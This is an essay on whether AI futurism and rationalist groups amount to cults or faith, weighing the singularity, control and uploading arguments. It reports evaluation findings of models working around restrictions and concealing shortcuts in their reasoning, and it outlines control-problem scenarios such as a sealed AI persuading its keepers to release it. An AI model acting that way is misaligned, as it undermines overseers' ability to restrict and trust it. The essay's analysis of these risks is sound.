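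Academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, threats and lack of sleep, but most of Brennan's interviewees thought beliefs were the main problem. Their best example is Snyder, whom LaSota had little opportunity to control. They also blamed the Zizians' decision theory. Yudkowsky and others have argued that it can be rational to follow a policy of never giving in to threats, since people who know about the policy will have no reason to threaten you. By Brennan's account, the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate when threatened. That does not follow, because a person can refuse a demand without attacking anyone. Escalating also works very badly against a police officer at a traffic stop, who doesn't know about the policy and has armed colleagues.

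Yet Brennan's comparisons suggest that beliefs alone were not enough to make a group unhealthy. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. His housemates helped him learn programming, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. At Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, were healthier than teams that spent their days working on one another's psychology. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking, mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help.

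People at Benton House and people in the abusive groups both thought the future of humanity was at stake, so that belief cannot explain why one household flourished while another group fell apart. It may explain why the problems became so severe once they began. How members spent their days and whether they had friends outside the group seem to matter more. But ten interviews are weak evidence for a general rule, and Brennan knew how each group had turned out before looking for the causes.

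Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, called the essay fascinating, agreed that the Zizians were not a complete anomaly, and likened Leverage's debugging to Scientology. A harsher reader, who had thought of rationalists as writers of long-winded fan fiction, imagined that people who read an L. Ron Hubbard novel in the 1950s were just as surprised to learn decades later that he was running a religion. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting. On this view, abuse and even murder occur in every large community, and reporters pay more attention when the accused has a philosophy.

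Brennan has also suggested that rationalism appeals to people who already distrust authority and enjoy secret knowledge. Sociologists call such people's social circles a "cultic milieu". If Brennan is right, some of these people might have joined a strange group anyway, and the Sequences may only have determined which kind. To find out, someone would have to compare the rationalists with other subcultures that attract similar people, such as the therapy and meditation groups for which the Bay Area was known long before LessWrong.

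### Is Anthropic a cult?

Critics have also applied the word to Anthropic, a far larger organisation. In November 2026, The Washington Post described its culture, drawing on interviews with more than ten current and former employees. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of the article, reports that even applicants for administrative jobs have a culture interview, and that one applicant had to read essays by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, beforehand. Employees call themselves "Ants". The company investigated a leak of Amodei's views on money from the Middle East and fired the person it identified as the source.

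The Znews article reports a remark that the interview tested whether an applicant was ready to join the "cult". It attributes the remark first to an applicant and then to a recruiter who wrote to the applicant after the rejection. If the recruiter made the remark, it may have been a joke to soften the bad news.

Another journalist, Palazzolo, writes in *The Cult of Anthropic* that the company may have the most ideologically devoted staff of any AI developer and that some researchers call them "cultish". She detects religious overtones in the "Dario Vision Quests", talks that Amodei gives to the whole company. Amodei says he resisted the name at first. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, and takes questions. Interviewers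 also ask candidates to weigh money against the mission, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026).

Vendrov (2026), a former employee, describes his experience in a junior position in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, which covers October 2022 to May 2023, when the company was much smaller. A recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and he was unsure whether the job depended on it. After a surprise sushi dinner, a co-founder wrote that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov soon doubted that the work served the mission, but he could not win the arguments, so he told himself to work harder and find better ones. He also found the leadership very responsive to criticism, and warns that his memories are weighted towards emotional moments.

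Some of this matches Lifton's list. The pledge and the rice and beans suggest a demand for purity, and Vendrov let the company's arguments override his own judgement for months. "Ants" and "Vision Quests" are private language, though fairly harmless. The firing shows that the company controls some information, but most companies would dismiss someone for leaking an executive's confidential views.

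The more serious signs of coercion are missing from these accounts. Vendrov resigned after about eight months, before he had earned any shares, according to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. He found work at another AI company and published his criticisms. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, two researchers still at Anthropic supported much of what he said in public. Nobody describes compulsory confession or an order to break with family. A controlling group also tends to take its members' money, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. The prospect of losing shares can be a powerful reason to stay, but this is true at any successful start-up.

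Ordinary employers do many of the same things. A religious charity or an animal rights group will usually ask applicants whether they share its aims, and Google's staff call themselves "Googlers". Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness to the "radical transparency" of Bridgewater, an investment firm whose founder, Ray Dalio, wanted employees to criticise even their seniors. Bridgewater recorded meetings and had colleagues rate one another in order to make money for its clients. These practices are closer to what Lifton calls confession than anything reported about Anthropic.

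*The Cult Deficit*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes the view that every transformative business has some cultish elements. In *Zero to One* (2014), the investor Peter Thiel argued that the best start-ups are like slightly less extreme cults, and that the main difference is that a cult is wrong about something important while a successful start-up is right. That difference is a poor test of how a group treats people, since a company could abuse its staff or treat them well whether or not it is right about the future.

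Agreement among employees who are free to leave may be a bigger problem at Anthropic than coercion. One former employee told The Washington Post that because staff saw themselves as responsible, they thought it right for the company to gain more power. According to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, the company told investors that it has a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment". But if it selects people who already accept its mission, they may not notice when a shared assumption is wrong, and that could matter a great deal to the public.

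### A few groups and many thousands of people

If Brennan's half-dozen groups had 50 members each, which is probably too generous, they would have had 300 in total, a small fraction of the many thousands of rationalists and effective altruists. Most of those people do not live in a group house or work for one another. Jonestown, where more than 900 people died in 1978, was a settlement of the Peoples Temple, which belonged to the Disciples of Christ, a mainstream Protestant denomination. Hardly anyone judges the denomination's other members by what happened there.

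The mainstream has weaker grounds for disowning some of these groups than others, though. Leverage organised two early effective altruism conferences, in 2013 and 2014, so it was once quite close to the centre of the movement. The Zizians, by contrast, were in open conflict with the leading rationalist organisations years before the killings. In 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a Center for Applied Rationality event. Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2021 that her own experience at and around the institute and the Center resembled some of what Curzi described at Leverage. Other rationalists disputed parts of her account.

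Yudkowsky himself warned of the danger in his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. He argued that a group can become cultish without any hidden flaw in its ideals, because people naturally favour their own side and resent its critics. He thought this happens by default, so the members of even a good cause have to keep working against it. He also thought it a mistake to answer "cultish, yes or no?" out of loyalty, and treated cultishness as a matter of degree, like the amount of energy an engine wastes.

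Most arguments about whether AI groups are cults would be better if they treated cultishness as a matter of degree. Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, guessed on the show that people start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of the traits they associate with cults, and that they do not clearly distinguish it from a group that has all of them. He thought the rationalists obviously had one of the traits, strongly held beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. Groups that are not usually called cults, such as Quakers and vegans, also have that trait.

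Yudkowsky's warning did not prevent the abusive groups from forming. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that the Sequences, which include his warning, provide the raw material for a cult, although Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running one. Brennan advises keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and having several friends who are not rationalists.

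## Do the predictions rest on faith or on argument?

Judging whether futurists have good reasons for their predictions requires setting out their arguments and looking for the weakest step in each. The way futurists treat one another does not show whether those reasons are good, because a group's conduct does not determine whether it is right about machines. The arguments differ enough that someone convinced by the case for smarter machines may still see no reason to expect people to live forever inside one.

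### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reached the intelligence explosion in three steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition outdo every person at all intellectual work, including the design of machines.
2. It could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

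The second step follows from the first. The third is less certain, because even if a machine can design a slightly better successor, the improvements may soon reach a limit. The argument also does not show that anyone will build the first such machine, though Good thought somebody would. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading systems.

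In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restructured the argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI within centuries.
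2. Once they have AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ within a few more decades.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within centuries, loosely speaking.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

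Chalmers gives two main arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, in that its parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to do it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose has objected that no computer can do everything a human mind does. Chalmers answers that if brains rely on exotic physics, engineers may be able to use the same physics. The philosopher John Searle has objected that a machine could behave just like a person without having a mind at all. Chalmers answers that a machine which acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

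Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. By contrast, engineers can usually improve computer programs and learning methods.

Critics of the intelligence explosion argument mostly attack premise 3. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, no machine will ever be 22 per cent more intelligent than the first.

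Chalmers does not claim to know which of these is closer to the truth. He points out that small differences between people seem to matter enormously in design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, and an average person would not have. He also admits that the result depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

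Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". If machines become better programmers than people, and better programmers can write still better ones, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will follow only if they are correlated with programming ability. That seems more likely for science than for wisdom or happiness, so an explosion could produce brilliant engineers with poor judgement. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue the process.

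### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil's argument starts from history, not from what a clever machine could do.

1. The amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys has grown exponentially for decades, through several changes of hardware.
2. This growth is one case of a general law, under which life and technology develop ever faster because each advance helps to produce the next.
3. The growth will therefore continue until computers have more than enough power to match a human brain.
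4. Brain scanning will improve quickly too, so engineers will be able to copy the way the brain works.

Kurzweil concluded from this in 2005 that there would be human-level AI by 2030. The trend he relied on is well documented, but his premise that it will continue is much weaker, because a trend can stop at any time if we don't understand what is driving it. People have also tried to show the acceleration by listing milestones such as the first vertebrates, the first mammals and the first humans. But anyone drawing up such a list today will probably remember more of the recent steps than the ancient ones, which alone would make history seem to speed up.

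After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a post that the case for a singularity begins by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Kurzweil's argument does begin that way, but the one Chalmers published does not. Chalmers wrote that hardware trends were a poor guide because the main difficulty was finding the right software.

Kurzweil has turned out to be closer to right about hardware than Chalmers was. Companies built today's systems largely by training neural networks with far more computing power. They did not have to copy the brain in detail, so the fourth premise was unnecessary, and Kurzweil's forecast has held up better than some of his reasons for it.

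A related argument concerns speed alone. If computers double in speed every two years, and machines as capable as people take over designing them, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996 and no longer endorses it. Physics rules out infinite speed, and a designer who thinks faster may still have to wait for a factory to make the chip. Chalmers concludes, more modestly, that machines might quickly approach the limits physics sets.

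### Why a superintelligence could be hard to control

People worried about controlling intelligent machines before any movement existed to spread the worry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Turing's 1951 remark that "at some stage" people should expect machines to take control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought such machines might lead to utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wanted to give them the aim of serving people. In his 1965 paper, he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

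The modern argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A machine can be extremely good at achieving a goal whether or not the goal is a sensible one.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that a machine has exactly the goals its makers want.
3. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources.
4. A machine far more intelligent than people could find ways around the restrictions they place on it.
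5. A superintelligence could therefore do enormous harm in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have.

The usual example is Nick Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which starts turning the Earth into paperclip factories. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) stresses that the danger is indifference, not malice. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction because they wanted its fur, and builders destroy anthills to make way for motorways. The argument does not require machines to have a wish to dominate, which weakens Yann LeCun's objection that they will not have evolved one.

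The third premise is more open to doubt. As Eden notes, the best-known argument that machines will try to preserve themselves applies only to certain kinds of machine in certain circumstances. A system that answers a question and then stops might not gain anything by staying on.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep control of AI, and Eden finds problems with all of them. Engineers could seal a machine off from the world, but it might persuade its keepers to let it out. They could limit it to yes-or-no answers, but companies and armies would be tempted to loosen that limit. They could give it human values, but people disagree about what those are, and it is largely impossible to guarantee that a complicated program does what its designers intended.

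That last difficulty has shrunk. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Programmers can define a certain kind of crash precisely enough to prove that a program will never have it, but nobody can yet define "serves human beings" that precisely.

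Probably the best reply to the whole argument is that engineers will learn to control these machines before they become dangerous, much as LeCun expects. He could be right, and the argument allows for this, since its conclusion is only that a superintelligence *could* do enormous harm. Predicting extinction also requires showing that engineers will probably fail, which depends on judgements about companies and governments as well as machines.

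### Would an uploaded person survive?

The case for uploading depends on the claims that a computer copy of a brain would be conscious and that it would be the same person as the original. No experiment has settled either one.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with tiny circuits that do exactly the same job, so the person behaves as before. If the finished circuit brain is not conscious, consciousness must have disappeared along the way. It could have vanished all at once, but it is hard to believe that one cell makes the difference between a mind and nothing. It could have faded, but then a half-conscious person would be sincerely insisting that everything was normal, which is also hard to believe. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on living tissue will not accept this,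 and Chalmers himself says nobody knows why brains are conscious.

The second claim is harder to defend. Suppose a scan copies Dave's brain into a computer and leaves Dave unharmed. The man who was scanned still seems to be Dave, and the program seems to be a copy. But if the program is only a copy while Dave lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make it Dave. On the other hand, suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with computer parts each month. He seems to survive each month's replacement, so he should still be there after the hundredth, when his whole brain is a computer.

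Both arguments are good, but they support opposite conclusions. Which one people find more convincing depends largely on what they think makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those who thought survival depends on a person's psychology, 67 per cent said the traveller would survive, compared with only 12 per cent of those who thought it depends on the body. Chalmers leans towards thinking that uploading could preserve a person, but he would hesitate to be uploaded all at once and would much prefer a gradual process.

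Kurzweil and Hans Moravec hold that a person is a pattern of information, a view Kurzweil calls "patternism". In *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that patternism leads to a contradiction. If someone runs two copies of Ann's pattern after her death, then on this view both copies are Ann, so they must be the same person. Yet one may live on the internet while the other has a robot body near a distant star. The futurists cannot avoid the problem by promising to make only one copy, because Moravec recommends making several as a safeguard against permanent death.

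Proudfoot also points out a problem with upgrading people. If Ann is just a pattern, then changing the pattern replaces her with someone else, and the endless upgrades futurists look forward to would be a long series of deaths. One could say that she survives if each new pattern is close enough to the last, but small changes add up, and after a thousand of them the result may have hardly anything in common with Ann.

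The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who replied to Proudfoot in the same volume, called this nitpicking. He argued that identity is vague in ordinary life too, since he shares almost nothing with himself as a small child except an unbroken history. That test would allow gradual replacement, but it rules out the most ambitious hopes, because a program that a future AI writes decades after someone's death has no unbroken history connecting it to that person.

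Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he is still alive would not be him, even if someone then destroyed the original. Yet he says his philosophy "remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to one's own understanding. The comparison is a little harsh, since philosophers and scientists often keep a theory while they look for a way around a problem. But Kurzweil has accepted a direct counterexample to his theory and is relying on that theory for his own survival.

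### The charge that belief in the singularity is fideism

Fideism is the view that faith does not depend on reason and may even be opposed to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*. The most direct argument that futurists are fideists is *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2011 abstract by Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, and Alexander Bringsjord. They expanded it into a book chapter with Paul Bello in 2012. Their argument has five steps.

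1. The singularity would be a momentous event that nobody has seen, much like the events in which religious people believe.
2. There are only three possible grounds for believing in such an event: a deductive argument, direct perception of the event, or faith.
3. No deductive argument for the singularity succeeds.
4. Nobody has perceived it, and what people can perceive counts against it, because "a sharp toddler" is far better at conversation than any computer.
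5. People who believe in the singularity are therefore fideists.

The second step leaves out how people usually form reasonable beliefs about the future, which is by using evidence to judge what is likely. A doctor who orders vaccines for next winter's flu season can't observe or deduce what it will be like, but is relying on evidence, not faith. Bringsjord and his co-authors do accept an "evident" argument in place of a proof, but even this milder standard leaves no obvious room for a forecast that is merely likely. Vernor Vinge, replying to the chapter, said that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. He had no objection to entrepreneurs having a little faith, but said that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

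For the third step, the 2012 chapter attacks Chalmers's first premise, that there will be AI. It argues that this is not certain, because human minds might be a more powerful kind of information processor than any ordinary computer, which could then never match them. But Chalmers never said it was certain. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The chapter also defines the singularity as something that will happen within a century, whereas Chalmers argued that it would happen within centuries if nothing prevented it. A person could accept everything in the chapter and still find his argument fairly persuasive.

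The fourth step has aged worst. Today's chatbots converse far better than any toddler. According to Vinge, the chapter also proposed its own milestone, a machine that could write a program from a simple mathematical description. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Bringsjord and his co-authors have a partial defence, because they said that believers were fideists whatever the future held. A guess can turn out to be right, so the success of AI in 2026 does not prove that anyone had good reasons in 2011, though it does give people good reasons now.

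On the fifth step, a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Charles Stross pointed out that having no evidence does not make someone a fideist. A fideist thinks faith can do without reason. Good and Chalmers gave reasons and invited people to criticize them, so they are plainly not fideists, even if their reasoning is mistaken.

Eden, who helped to edit the book in which the chapter appeared, complains that critics who call concern about AI cultish or apocalyptic make it seem that there is nothing to discuss. His report found that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration, and a break in history beyond which people cannot foresee events. But the accounts describe two very different futures, one in which machines become far more intelligent than people and may destroy them, and another in which people merge with technology and overcome disease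 and ageing. Newspapers often confuse the two, and so do critics who treat hope of immortality as evidence against a warning about extinction.

This does not refute Bringsjord and his co-authors, who said clearly that they meant only the prediction about intelligent machines. Eden is not neutral, since the board of his think tank included David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. But his distinction is useful because critics who use it have to say which prediction they are calling faith.

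### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

The claim that machines can match human experts now has strong support. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Machines also do well at practical work. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

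AI systems are still less reliable than this suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got at least 96 per cent right on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed questions. Most of the errors involved visual perception. A system can therefore surpass the best mathematicians and still misread a simple picture. "AI" in Chalmers's sense, meaning at least as intelligent as an average person, has arrived for many tasks but not all.

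There is also good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though it does not yet establish an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude also wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company added in September. Chalmers's restated argument is about exactly these abilities, since a machine that improves at AI research can help to build its successor.

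But the share of projects that Claude leads doesn't show how fast the company is progressing. If Claude leads a quarter of them, the company may be moving much faster, or it may be running many more projects that all wait for the same scarce chips. The proportionality thesis is about what happens over several generations, which nobody has measured. Experience in other sciences suggests that when AI speeds up thinking, testing can become the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent also said that their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

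The evidence for loss of control is strong for small failures and indirect for large ones. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for what the model wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a new model because it fell short in safety tests.

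These cases support the premise that companies cannot reliably give a machine the goals they want. They give much less support to the premise that machines will try to gather resources or stay switched on, because a model that cheats on a task is not trying to do either. Google also found that its new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Nobody can observe a superintelligence before one exists, so predictions of the worst outcomes have to rely on the argument and on how well it fits these smaller cases, which together justify serious worry but not certainty.

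Evidence for radical life extension is slight. No treatment has made people live beyond the longest natural lifespans, and the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122. Nothing in physics rules out a much longer life, and AI may well find useful drugs. But researchers can be sure that a drug adds thirty years to people's lives only by waiting to see how long they live, and AI cannot shorten that wait by much. The possibility of success is enough reason to fund research on ageing, but not to expect to live for a thousand years.

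The case for uploading is even weaker. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not record everything the cells do. Proudfoot objects that futurists rarely say how much detail a copy would need, and that "enough to be conscious" is not an answer an engineer can use. Even complete technical success would not settle whether the upload was the same person. An uploaded Dave would remember Dave's childhood and insist that he was Dave whether or not Dave had survived.

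The last claim is that intelligence will spread through the universe and wake it up, as Kurzweil and Moravec imagine. It has almost no evidence of its own. It requires machines that can travel between the stars, have the goal of doing so, and keep that goal for millions of years. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that the pace of change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come next, but according to Eden he sees no reason to think this step matters more than earlier ones in cosmic history. Chaisson's view is consistent with all the evidence about AI.

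### Which claims still fit the word "faith"?

Futurism consists of several claims, so no single argument can show whether it rests on faith. Strong evidence for one claim also does little to support the more distant ones, so machines' current ability to prove theorems doesn't justify confidence in the whole set. Suppose, for illustration, that expert-level machines, faster AI research, radical life extension, uploading and a cosmic destiny each had an 80 per cent chance of coming true if the ones before it did. The chance of all five would be only about one in three.

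"Faith" fits best where futurists are confident without evidence or a worked-out argument. The clearest example is the hope that future machines will bring back the dead by simulating them. Moravec thinks the machines could reconstruct past lives from traces left in the solar system. Proudfoot replies that the same traces would fit many different pasts, and that the machines could not tell which was real. It is also unclear why the machines would want to resurrect anyone. Frank Tipler argues that they will feel obliged to honour their makers as children honour their parents, but people do not feel obliged to resurrect the apes they descend from.

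Readers also have no way to check promises of bliss. Bostrom's imaginary posthuman says that its happiness is beyond anything human words can describe. Proudfoot compares this to what the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides said about the world to come. A more intelligent being might be happier than people are, but it might also be bored or see more clearly than they do that its life had no point.

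The word "faith" also fits anyone who thinks a law of history guarantees the outcome. Kurzweil's curve is evidence about computers, but no curve can guarantee that governments will allow the next step or that war will not prevent it. Chalmers avoided this mistake by adding "absent defeaters" to every premise.

The word "faith" fits much less well when people have an argument but trust it too much. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone has gone beyond the evidence, and so has someone who is certain that engineers will make it safe. But both can point to premises that opponents can dispute and that new results could weaken.

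People can also hold a well-supported belief on faith. Most Americans who fear AI could probably not state Good's premises, just as most people who take antibiotics could not explain how the drugs work. We can infer something from this about how people hold the belief, but very little about whether it is well supported. Some of Kurzweil's beliefs are better supported than others. His old forecast that machines would match people by 2030 now looks reasonable, while his hope of resurrecting his father depends on information that may no longer exist.

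## What do believers do when a prediction fails?

How people respond when events contradict a belief can help show whether they hold it as a creed or as a forecast. A forecaster should admit the error and change the estimate. Recent archival work has cast serious doubt on the most famous study of failed prophecy, which reported that religious believers instead preach harder than before.

### The flood of 1954

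In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on 21 December. Flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, along with several paid observers, joined the group by posing as believers. The psychologists described the events in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message saying that the flood had been called off because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had been avoiding reporters now called them to share the news.

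Festinger and his colleagues thought that people who have given up a great deal for a belief find it painful to admit it was false. If their friends share the belief, they can reassure one another, and each new convert reassures them further, so they keep the belief and preach it more. *When Prophecy Fails* applied this explanation to the Millerites, who had expected Christ to return in 1844, and hinted that it might explain the rise of Christianity.

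Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the group had sought converts all along and dropped the prophecy soon after it failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had published her warning in a magazine in September. The book also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book counted this as part of a quiet period. An Air Force sergeant got much the same treatment on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, and the book presented this as an example of the group's energetic preaching.

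The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith. Laughead replied that he himself had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took this as support for Festinger's theory. He then went back into the house and declared that his doubts had gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message saying the flood had been cancelled.

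The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on channelling aliens for the rest of her life, but she does not defend the prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her collected teachings.

Kelly makes a strong case that the failed prediction did not turn a secretive group into a preaching one. His claim that members simply stopped believing is a little weaker. Laughead suggested afterwards that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a reinterpretation than a retraction. In May 1955 he and his wife were waiting for another saucer, although a different psychic had predicted that one.

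Later research gives the preaching claim little support. Kelly reports that a Pentecostal group did not start preaching when the apocalypse it predicted did not happen, that a Baha'i group shrank and lost its enthusiasm, and that two studies found Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts after predicted dates passed without event. Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, held that many groups survive failed predictions. Kelly replies that survivors are easier for researchers to find. Of the five groups Melton counted as survivors, he says, two fell apart at once and a third lost many of its members.

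Only part of the classic claim still stands. Some movements outlive a failed date, often by reinterpreting it. The Millerites who became Seventh-day Adventists decided that 1844 had been the right year, but that the event had taken place in heaven. Other believers give up, as most of Martin's followers seem to have done, but that didn't make her group any less religious. So abandoning a failed date doesn't show that futurists were forecasting. What they said beforehand and how they explain the change matter more.

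### What a creed and a forecast each predict

If AI futurism is a religion, its followers should keep to fixed dates, explain failures as hidden successes and drive out doubters. If it is forecasting, they should state probabilities in advance, publish their errors and move their dates both earlier and later. The direction of these revisions is especially informative, because a prophet who keeps postponing the end always moves the date later. An honest forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, since anyone who already expects next year's estimate to be later should adopt the later date now.

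### Do futurists expect the future just in time?

Critics have suggested that the dates futurists predict come from wishful thinking. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that people who predicted mind uploading tended to expect it at about the time they would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and in 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law. It holds that people predict a technology they long for will arrive just before they would otherwise die.

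Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their collection held 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could find a predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with the year that person could expect to die. Under the law, most predicted dates should fall shortly before that year. The dates were widely scattered instead, and Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the law.

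The predictions did show a different pattern that should worry futurists. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, the most common range among both experts and non-experts. A date that close is exciting, but most people will have forgotten the prediction by the time it falls due. Yudkowsky's institute commissioned the collection and was not neutral, but this second result hardly makes it look good.

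The Maes-Garreau law also assumes that people want to see the event they predict, which is untrue of those who expect it to kill them. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had suspected forecasters of choosing early dates because they hoped to live to see human-level AI. After a discussion of one well-known estimate, the reader decided that it was instead biased toward a later date.

### Kurzweil's 2045

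Ray Kurzweil comes closest to having a fixed date. In 2005 he set the singularity for 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He would be 97 by then, and he hopes medicine will keep him alive that long. The date has not yet passed, and computers have improved much as he expected, so keeping it is not dogmatic in itself. But AI has surprised nearly everyone since 2005, and it is odd that none of the surprises changed his date.

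Some enthusiasts treated the year 2045 with something like devotion. An online group called Singularity 2045 asked people to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. One suggested message was "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity2045." The group said that greater awareness would bring the singularity sooner, and it wanted this to happen by 2045 at the latest.

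The monthly message looks much like a ritual. A medical charity might also say that awareness will bring a cure sooner, but it would not time its letters to match the year of the cure. Two well-known transhumanists, Michael Anissimov and Aubrey de Grey, were among the group's administrators, though another futurist hoped they had joined only for the publicity. Someone else in the same discussion was more bothered by people who called the singularity their retirement plan, a habit François Chollet later complained about.

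### The revisions of "AI 2027"

The record is much fuller for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes in detail how AI might take over AI research in 2027 and then escape human control. The group described itself as "highly uncertain".

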